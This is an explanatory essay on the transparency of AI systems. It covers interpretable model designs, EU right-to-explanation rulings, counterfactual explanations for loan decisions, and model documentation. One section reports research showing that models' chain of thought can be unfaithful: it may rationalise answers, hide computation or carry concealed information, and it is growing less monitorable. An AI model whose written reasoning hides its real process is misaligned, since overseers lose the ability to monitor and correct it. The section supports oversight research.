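Every module before the query passes on an attention mask, a grid over the image with a number between 0 and 1 at each position. People can view it as a heat map. After the third step, the map should be bright over the large metal sphere and dark elsewhere. If it is already bright over a rubber object after the second step, the error arose in the module that looks for metal. Some operations are simple enough that the team wrote them by hand. To combine two masks with "and", the network takes the smaller number at each position, and for "or" it takes the larger.

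These masks look like saliency maps, but they are part of the calculation, because each module has to use the mask it receives. The team compared them with a post-hoc visualisation of an older network. Changing that network's last step from a question about colour to one about size also changed the visualisation of an earlier step, even though that step was the same.

The masks helped the team find faults. Some masks were faintly bright over empty background, so the team added a penalty for unnecessary attention during training. Others were too coarse to separate objects that stood close together. In one scene the network output "sphere" for a cylinder, and the team corrected the mistake by using a grid of 28 by 28 positions instead of 14 by 14. The team also measured how often the centre of a highlighted region fell on the right object. Precision, the share of highlighted regions that were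 correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.98, and recall, the share of correct objects that the masks highlighted, rose from 0.86 to 0.99.

Accuracy on CLEVR rose from 98.7% to 99.1%, a record in 2018. Humans scored 92.6%, the best rival network scored 98.9%, and two earlier modular networks with viewable attention scored 72.1% and 88.8%. The penalty alone lowered accuracy to 98.5%, and the improvement came only with the finer grid. The cleaner masks may therefore have reduced accuracy slightly, but they also helped the team find another fault, and fixing it more than made up the loss.

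In a harder test, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow during training, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. When the team swapped the two sets of colours, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%. The masks showed that the network had tied shape to colour, as the module for cubes missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder. The network identified only 22% of shapes in the new combinations, compared with 90% in the familiar ones. After further training on 3,000 images with the new combinations, it scored above 96% on both the familiar and the new combinations.

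People can't view the output of the query module or of the module that compares two properties, so if the network finds the right cube but gives the wrong colour, the masks do not explain why. The design also depends on knowing every necessary operation in advance, and the team supplied the correct sequence of steps during training. This is possible for questions about cubes and spheres, but nobody could list the operations needed for everything people ask a chatbot.

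### Language models built to be interpretable

A language model calculates with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, each connecting two parts of the network. In an ordinary, or "dense", model, nearly all the weights are nonzero, so almost every part can affect every other. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance on that task, and called the remaining part a circuit.

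One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. A later component uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model produces. When the team removed a circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on that circuit's task collapsed. The circuit alone was enough to do the task.

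Their study of nested lists is better evidence of understanding, because they used a circuit to predict a mistake. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list wrongly, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

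The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with similar training results. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Interpreting each of three circuits, all for tasks with only two possible answers, also took a researcher about a day. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain many of a sparse model's remaining weights one by one, which is not true of dense models.

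Another approach builds the model around concepts that people already understand. A *concept bottleneck* model first estimates how far each concept on a list applies to the input, then calculates its output from those estimates alone. A bank's model might estimate how far "unstable income" and "recent missed payments" apply to an applicant, then add up their effects. The model loses any information the list doesn't cover, and the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this often reduces accuracy. Another survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), found that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

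More recent work suggests that the trade-off can be much smaller. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, presents Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and trained a separate system to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with these concepts. The model has a concept layer just before its output, plus a channel for information that no named concept covers. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from this layer, so a person can see which concepts raised the score and by how much, and can strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

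Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. The gap reflects both the concept layer and the smaller amount of training. To separate these effects more cleanly, the developer trained smaller models with and without the layer. As training computing power increased a thousandfold, the layer's small reduction in performance stayed constant, and the models' concepts became easier to understand. These are the developer's own measurements, and applying the pattern to much larger models is still an extrapolation.

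Steerling-8B is also less readable than the quotation-mark circuit. Its concept layer sits on top of an ordinary network, so an inspector could see that "unstable income" pushed the model towards recommending a refusal, and which words in the file mattered, but could not follow the calculation that connected them. Still, its design is a more practical basis for new products than a model that costs hundreds of times more to run. *From Found to Designed* (2026) proposes that developers treat concepts as a basic design choice, like how a model divides text into tokens.

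### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her evidence is strongest for structured data, that is, tables whose columns have a clear meaning. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more, because it exposed problems in the data that the team could correct. In criminal justice, she reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Having more factors also leads to more data-entry errors. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS forms will contain a mistake.

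The bank's data, such as income, debts and missed payments, are of this structured kind, so the bank should have to show that a points table performs noticeably worse before it uses a neural network. It might be able to, since a difference of one percentage point in accuracy would affect 2,000 decisions among 200,000 applicants. But the bank has to measure the difference, and can't assume there is one just because complex models do better on photographs or text. For language models, the penalty for interpretability has so far ranged from modest for Steerling-8B to enormous for sparse models, so Rudin's conclusion does not carry over to them.

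Companies can have a reason to prefer an opaque model even if it is no more accurate. A firm that charges for each prediction could hardly sell a model made of three rules that any court could copy. Rudin sees policy as the only solution.

### What models write about their own reasoning

Many of the strongest language models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, but this text can be unfaithful to how they reached the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The model may write a justification for an answer it has already reached. It may need the extra computation that happens while it writes, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the exact choice of words may carry hidden information.

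Mayne and colleagues tested whether models' explanations of their own answers help to predict what they do next. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Other models then had to predict the answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated what share of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

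gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, and chains of thought gave similar results. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when those models were stronger.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue straight again.

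A model's written reasoning is therefore useful evidence of how it works, but not a reliable record, and it is becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra reveals less than its predecessor's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) expects the problem to grow as models become more capable. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes a full set of tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness.

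### Readable to whom

In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif points out that transparency can mean either a property of a system or the situation of a person trying to understand it. People disagree about readable models partly because of this ambiguity. An engineer might be able to follow every step of a model that the person it affects can't understand at all.

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), distinguishes three forms of transparency, which can be used to work out what each person needs. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the general rule by which a system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that rule. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the data and the hardware. Each can exist without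 the others. In a small neural network, for example, an engineer could trace the response of every neuron and still be unable to state the rule the network had learned.

Creel's examples suggest whom each form serves. Doctors who use a diagnostic tool need functional transparency. For example, they need to know that it diagnosed flu because the patient had a headache and was sneezing but not tired. A step-by-step trace of the program "would be useless to the doctors", but it could help the developers who maintain the tool, who need structural transparency. Defendants may need run transparency, because a risk score can inherit bias from arrest records, and that bias would not show in the algorithm or the code. Scientists need it too, because cosmic rays can corrupt the data from a balloon-borne telescope.

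In the loan example, functional transparency would help the loan officer and the supervisor judge whether the bank's rule is reasonable. Structural transparency would help the software firm find a programming error. The applicant, or an ombudsman acting for her, would need run transparency to discover that someone had mistyped her income. A points table provides functional transparency but can't reveal the typing error, so the bank needs good records even if its model is perfectly readable.

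Creel is also less critical of post-hoc methods than Rudin is. She credits LIME with limited functional transparency because it identifies features that matter to a particular decision, even though the original system never performs the calculation that LIME describes. That may be enough for a doctor who can compare the result with an examination of the patient, but it is much less helpful to an applicant who has only the bank's letter.

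A readable model can still help people who never read it. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they could see the omission and weigh the seriousness themselves. A loan officer could likewise notice that the bank's table leaves out an applicant's new job. However, only experiments with users can show whether people make better decisions with simple models.

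The applicant herself may gain little, since even with a published table she could be unsure which entry led to the refusal. The bank could easily use the table to work out a counterfactual explanation, such as how much lower her debts would have had to be for her to get the loan, but someone at the bank still has to calculate it and send it to her.

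## Explanations owed to the person affected by a decision

A readable model helps a refused loan applicant only if someone explains how it assessed her application. Some lawyers and consumer groups therefore treat transparency as primarily a duty to the person a decision affects. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) say an explanation can help her understand why the bank refused her, give her grounds to contest the refusal, or show her what to change to get a loan next time. Each aim calls for different information. To contest the refusal, she may need to know that the bank wrongly recorded a missed payment, whereas to plan her next application she needs to know how much more she would have to earn.

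The main argument for a duty to explain decisions is that the affected person's other rights depend on it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), argues that people cannot detect a mistake or challenge discrimination if they do not know how a company reached its decision. It quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who points out that anyone with a right to correct errors needs to be able to see them. BEUC also expects companies to avoid discriminatory criteria if they know they will have to disclose them, but gives no evidence for this.

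### Whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still give their point of view, ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

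Neither article uses the word "explanation", which appears only in Recital 71. The recital is part of the preamble, so it helps courts interpret the law but is not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to have a particular decision explained. They added that even if such a right existed, it would cover only fully automated decisions with serious effects.

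Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in the same year. They argued that information about a decision's logic is meaningful only if it helps the person to use her rights, so an organisation that provides such information has in effect explained the decision. Felzmann and colleagues leaned towards this reading in their 2019 article, but found it unclear how detailed a meaningful explanation had to be. They wanted to judge the level of detail from the point of view of the person asking, who should be able to identify the main factors in the decision or see how changing one of them would alter it.

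### The refused phone contract

The dispute reached the EU's highest court after a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract that cost €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency refused, citing a trade secret, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled against it. The agency had told CK only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

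CK still got no explanation, because the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. She went to court again. The new court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what the agency told her.

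In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court held that she could not effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

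The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It suggested that the Austrian court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why its actual assessment of CK differed from the more favorable one it had sent her.

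Trade secrets can limit what the person affected learns, but the organisation cannot decide this alone. It must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and determines how much the person may see. A bank could therefore withhold its formula from an applicant, but it would still have to show it to the authority or court reviewing her explanation. The Court accordingly ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

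The ruling rejects the view that no right to explanation exists, but confirms that the right covers only automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. Wachter and Mittelstadt, two of the three scholars who had denied that the right existed, had also proposed the kind of explanation that the Court suggested might satisfy it.

### Rulings and guidance in 2026

A bank often buys a credit score from an agency and makes the final decision itself. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that the score can count as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. How the bank used the score can still be a problem to prove.

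Germany's Federal Court of Justice dealt with that problem on 21 October 2026, in four cases against the credit bureau SCHUFA. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the written judgments. Each claimant had received a letter with the data SCHUFA held, the scores it had sent to companies and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. They wanted to know more about how SCHUFA calculated the scores. SCHUFA won its appeals, and a court in Dresden must hear the cases again.

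The court's reasons favour consumers more than the outcome does. If a score determined whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. The judges also named six regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. But they doubted that the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves, and they told the claimants to rewrite two vague requests.

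The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of April 2026 is more specific about what an explanation should contain. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a general and a personal explanation. An organisation should publish the general explanation of the process without being asked, usually before it decides. On request, it should also give a personal explanation with the data it used, the weight of each factor in that decision and any intermediate scores. A short first layer should cover people's rights and the most relevant data, and link to the details. The authority also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" unclear. A bank that writes "your payment history may have affected the result" would therefore need to find out whether it did.

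Breaches of Article 22 can be expensive. Duman (2026), in *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine*, reports that Uber was fined for deactivating drivers automatically without human review. However, a company can add a human reviewer and still tell the driver very little.

### Decisions in which a person takes part

Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant after reviewing her credit score and file. The decision is not fully automated, so the GDPR right may not apply unless the score was decisive. Article 86 of the AI Act covers more of these mixed decisions. It applies when a deployer decides "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk AI system, such as one used for credit scoring, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). She can then ask the deployer for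 "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

An explanation of the system's role could help someone in the position of the SCHUFA claimants. They have to establish that a score was decisive, but the bank holds the evidence of how it used the score. The explanation would provide some of that evidence.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, its practical effect is likely to be limited because it is secondary to the GDPR and covers only high-risk systems. BEUC considers the AI Act and the GDPR complementary and wants official guidelines to connect them to complaints. Under its proposal, deployers would offer explanations without waiting for a request and would have to give reasons if they refused to explain a decision. A consumer who suspected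 a breach could complain to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act.

BEUC hopes that explanations will also show whether a system used biased data or lacked proper validation. This would be hard to show in an explanation of a single decision. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is probably the best way to uncover systematic bias.

### How to find a counterfactual explanation

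A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a decision to come out otherwise. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a person with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that the lender would have offered one if their income had been £45,000. This explains how the decision depends on facts about the person without describing the inside of the model.

A lender can find such a statement by turning the usual training process around. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit past cases. To find a counterfactual, the computer keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data until the output reaches the desired value. Wachter and colleagues express this as an optimisation:

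minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is the altered version, f is the model and y′ is the result she wants. The first term grows as the model's output moves away from that result, and the second grows as the altered data move away from her real data. The number λ sets how much weight the first term gets. The computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then increases λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. Because a search can end at a poor answer, the researchers run it from several random starting points and keep the best answer. The other answers can serve as alternative explanations.

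Everything then depends on what counts as a small change. A difference of 1 means little in an income measured in euros and a lot in the number of missed payments. The researchers therefore suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ on a feature. The lender calculates it by finding the feature's median, then taking the median of each person's distance from it. A feature that varies widely can thus change more before the altered data count as far away. Adding up the absolute changes also tends to produce answers that alter only a few features and so are easier to put in a letter.

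Wachter and colleagues tried this on a neural network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. A cruder measure of distance gave absurd answers, such as fractional values for race. When they allowed only real categories for race, it still gave grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. The distance measure above gave usable answers. For example, one student with a low prediction would have been predicted an average grade if their exam score had been 34.9 instead of 18.3.

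For the black students in the examples, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white. The students could not act on that change, but it was evidence that the prediction depended on race and might be discriminatory. Even if a counterfactual leaves race unchanged, race may still have affected the decision, because each counterfactual shows only some of the ways the result depends on the data.

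### Two true explanations

An invented lender with a very simple rule shows how much freedom the method leaves:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands of euros − 0.5 × missed payments

The lender accepts anyone who scores at least 1.0. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has missed one payment scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the lender refuses her. Either of two changes would have been enough for her to be accepted.

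| | Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her application | €30,000 | 1 | 0.7 | Refuse |
| With a higher income | €37,500 | 1 | 1.0 | Accept |
| Without the missed payment | €30,000 | 0 | 1.2 | Accept |

The lender still has to decide which explanation to give her. A search for a score of exactly 1.0 could propose 0.4 missed payments, so the lender first has to restrict that feature to whole numbers. It then compares the two changes by dividing each by the median absolute deviation of its feature. Suppose this deviation is €10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. The extra €7,500 is then a distance of 0.75 and the missed payment a distance of 1, so the income explanation is closer. If incomes vary less, with a deviation of €5,000, the extra income is a distance of 1.5 and the missed payment becomes the closer explanation, even though her application and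 the scoring rule are the same.

The reason the lender gives affects what the applicant does next. If the lender mentions only her income, she may look for better-paid work. If it mentions the missed payment, she may recognise a bill she paid on time and have the record corrected, in which case she would already qualify. A lender that wanted to avoid disputes could therefore send everyone the income explanation without lying.

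Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several different counterfactuals, and suggest taking into account what a person can change. Choosing them is easy with two factors, but with 50, someone has to choose among many combinations. A regulator could require the lender to list every recorded fact that, if changed by itself, would have reversed the decision, including facts the applicant cannot change. The applicant should also get a copy of her data, to which Article 15 already entitles her, because the list may miss an error that affected the decision only in combination with something else.

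Even a well-chosen counterfactual does not guarantee a loan. It assumes everything else stays the same, but an applicant who changes jobs to earn €37,500 also becomes a new employee, which might count against her in a more realistic model. The lender may also have replaced the model by the time she applies again. The Dutch draft guidance accepts comparative explanations of this kind, but warns that organisations may need to supplement them.

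### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Neither explanation shows the applicant whether the rule is reasonable. Each missed payment subtracts 0.5 points and each additional €1,000 of income adds 0.04, so one missed payment cancels out €12,500 of income, and she might well ask why. The lender could have good evidence from past loans or could have copied the number from a competitor, and both counterfactuals would be true in either case.

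Transparency by Design borrows its criteria for acceptable inferences from Wachter and Mittelstadt, who want to give people a legal right to reasonable inferences. As Felzmann and colleagues describe it in their 2019 article, the right would apply to inferences that are hard to verify, such as predictions and opinions, and that invade people's privacy or could damage their reputation. The organisation would have to justify these inferences before it made a decision. Article 15(1)(h), as the Court of Justice interpreted it, only requires the organisation to explain the principles it actually applied, whether or not they are reasonable.

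Such a right would let a loan applicant challenge an inference from her shopping habits even if the bank had recorded every purchase correctly. But it would be harder to administer than a right to an explanation. Nobody can verify whether she would have defaulted on a loan she never received, so the evidence has to come from groups of similar borrowers, and few applicants could judge its quality. The bank could give her a short statement of its reasons, but a regulator or an expert would probably have to check the statistics.

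### The burden on the applicant

In their 2017 article *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale called a right to explanation "probably not the remedy you are looking for". The right leaves it to individuals to challenge automated decisions. A person has to know that a system made the decision, request an explanation, understand it and then start a dispute. People who are short of money, ill or unfamiliar with official letters may need a loan more than others do but be less able to take these steps.

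CK's case strongly supports this objection. She had help from a regulator and won in court in 2019, yet more than five years later judges were still deciding what the agency owed her. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long. Felzmann and colleagues could not find reliable figures on how often people made access requests to large companies or used Article 22, so in 2019 there was little evidence that many people used these rights.

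Still, one persistent claimant can help many others. CK's case established a rule for every credit agency in the EU, and a consumer organisation can use it without each customer having to become an expert. Under BEUC's proposal for automatic explanations, applicants would not have to ask for one, but they would still have to notice that something was wrong and act on it. The objection is a good reason to add inspections but a weaker one to abolish individual rights, because an inspector who tests the model on thousands of files will seldom know that one applicant paid a particular bill on time.

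### Whether explanations let people cheat

The bank's fear of manipulation also applies to individual explanations, because even a few letters to applicants can reveal much of a simple rule. In the invented case, one applicant learns that she needs €37,500 with one missed payment. If another learns that he needs €25,000 with none, they can together work out the lender's entire rule for accepting or refusing applicants.

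Telling applicants a lending rule is harmless if they can satisfy it only by becoming safer borrowers. An applicant who earns more and pays her bills on time has improved her finances, and the lender can check her payslips. Disclosing indirect signals is riskier. If the lender gave points for buying from certain shops, applicants could change where they shopped without becoming any more likely to repay. The lender would then have a reason to keep the signal secret, but also to look for a better one.

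The Dutch draft guidance sensibly says that a general fear of manipulation does not justify withholding an explanation. The organisation has to identify a concrete risk, try to explain what the algorithm does without revealing the sensitive part, and tell the person that it has limited the explanation and why. A bank might, for example, disclose the role of income and missed payments but withhold the details of a fraud check.

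### Whether machines face a higher standard than people

Human decisions are opaque too. A loan officer may say he refused an applicant because her debts were too high when the real reason was that he disliked her manner, and he may not know this himself. In an article first published in 2018, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that many demands for explainable algorithms set a higher standard than people could meet. When a person explains a decision, others expect reasons, not a description of what happened in his brain. On this view, an algorithm that can give comparable reasons should not have to reveal its inner workings.

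Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in defence of a double standard. They argued that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, using automated driving as an example. Two features of lending support their conclusion. A faulty model may misjudge applicants at every branch, while a biased officer affects only the applicants he handles. A model is also much easier to examine, because a bank can run the same file a thousand times with one detail changed. An officer given the same test would remember the first version, which could influence his later decisions.

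These differences justify stricter testing of models more clearly than they justify longer letters to applicants. EU law already requires letters close to what Zerilli and colleagues consider fair. The Court of Justice requires intelligible reasons and expressly rejects a formula as a substitute. The double standard is more about who has to give reasons. If the loan officer refuses the applicant without using any AI system, neither Article 15(1)(h) nor Article 86 obliges the bank to explain the refusal.

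## Public documentation of AI models and their developers

A developer that publishes documentation describes its model in a standard form for everyone who might use, study or regulate it, whereas an explanation letter tells one person about one decision. Readers can also use the documentation to compare the model with its rivals. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, trace the idea partly to nutrition labels, which let shoppers compare food products.

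Suppose the loan applicant's bank wants a language model to summarise bank statements for its loan officers. It would probably rent or download a *foundation model*, a large model that is trained on broad data and that many businesses adapt to their own uses. Any fault in the model could affect the bank's applicants and the customers of every other business that uses it. Outsiders can test for some faults. According to *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), academics and nonprofits examine bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers do. But only developers can report with authority where their training data came from, what a model cost to build or who did the content moderation. Interviews for the same study suggest that developers give such disclosures low priority unless the disclosures help sell the product or a law requires them.

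### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

A *datasheet* describes a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the name from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. They wanted the makers of a dataset to explain why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what it is suitable for.

A *model card* describes a trained model, including its intended uses, test results and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format at Google in 2019. They wanted developers to break down test results by group, because a model can work well on average but badly for some groups, such as older people. A *system card* is meant to cover the whole product, including the filters, tools and instructions around the model.

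| Document | Subject | What the bank might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Whether the training data included statements from self-employed people |
| Model card | A trained model | How often the model makes mistakes with their statements |
| System card | A model and the product around it | Whether the product catches instructions that someone has hidden in a statement |

In practice, the last two overlap. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most system cards concentrate on the model and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls, logging and limits on use. Few developers update their cards to include failures discovered after release.

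OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra similarly documents a current model. The overview is not limited to good news, since it includes the finding, mentioned earlier, that the model's chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's. But OpenAI still chose which tests to run and how to describe them.

### What developers write in their cards

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, encourages them to add a model card to each one. Liang and colleagues found that in October 2022 only 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models, about 43%, had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then used keywords to identify which sections the cards contained.

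| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers explained how they had built a model, but few explained what it could not do. Developers who published test results tended to give a single overall figure, which hides the differences between groups that Mitchell and colleagues wanted to expose. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 seem to have come from software that wrote part of the model card automatically.

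The researchers also tested whether better cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared the change in downloads, from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, with the change for 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by about 2%, the same as in the comparison group, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. The experiment is weak evidence that cards attract users, and it doesn't show that anyone read about a model's limitations before using it.

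In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded foundation models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All were open-weight, meaning anyone could download their weights. Of the 500, 498 had a model card and 376 had some safety information, but only 106 had an acceptable use policy.

Much of the safety information was too vague to use. A developer might warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how it tested the model or when the safeguards fail. Developers also rarely disclosed in a standard way whether they had trained a model on another model's output, so a bank could not tell whether its model had inherited faults from one the bank had never considered.

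Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation. In 2022, by contrast, the 100 most downloaded models had model cards 2.7 times as long as the average. Both findings can be true, because the newer study included only popular models. Popular models may be better documented than rarely used ones, but among popular models, those with more downloads were not documented more thoroughly.

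More recent audits show that documentation is hard to measure. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limits, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined 26 models that write computer code and found that none of their cards had the standard field for carbon emissions, although the developers' technical papers contained more environmental information. An audit that reads only the cards can therefore miss information a developer has published elsewhere. It can also give developers credit for fields they filled in with nothing meaningful, which *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found in some model descriptions.

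Differences in format also make comparison difficult. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) counted 947 different section names across the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards. Information about usage alone appeared under 97 labels. Free Systems' *Model Cards* website presents AI companies' model cards as a set of trading cards to help readers compare models and find gaps in the reporting.

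### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies instead of individual documents. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published it since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit.

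The indicators fall into three domains. The 34 *upstream* indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. One is whether the developer disclosed how much energy the final training run used. The 30 *model* indicators cover the model's properties and release, including whether the developer tested for risks and published the results when it released the model. The 36 *downstream* indicators cover the model's use and its consequences. A company can earn a point by publishing figures on how often it enforces its usage policy.

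The researchers asked 23 companies for a report on each one's most important model, and seven agreed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company explained that its team was too busy. The researchers then chose six other companies for their importance and compiled reports on them from public sources. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the same sources. For each company, it found information the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators, and missed information they had found on 4 to 16. People still had to check its findings, because some were irrelevant.

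Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. They settled the rest by discussion and sent each company its results. Companies could then correct mistakes or disclose more, and scores rose by almost 10 points on average.

### The results for 2025

| Company | Model scored in 2025 | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who prepared the 2025 report |
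|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 60 | 31 | Company |
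| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 55 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | Grok 3 | – | 14 | Index team |

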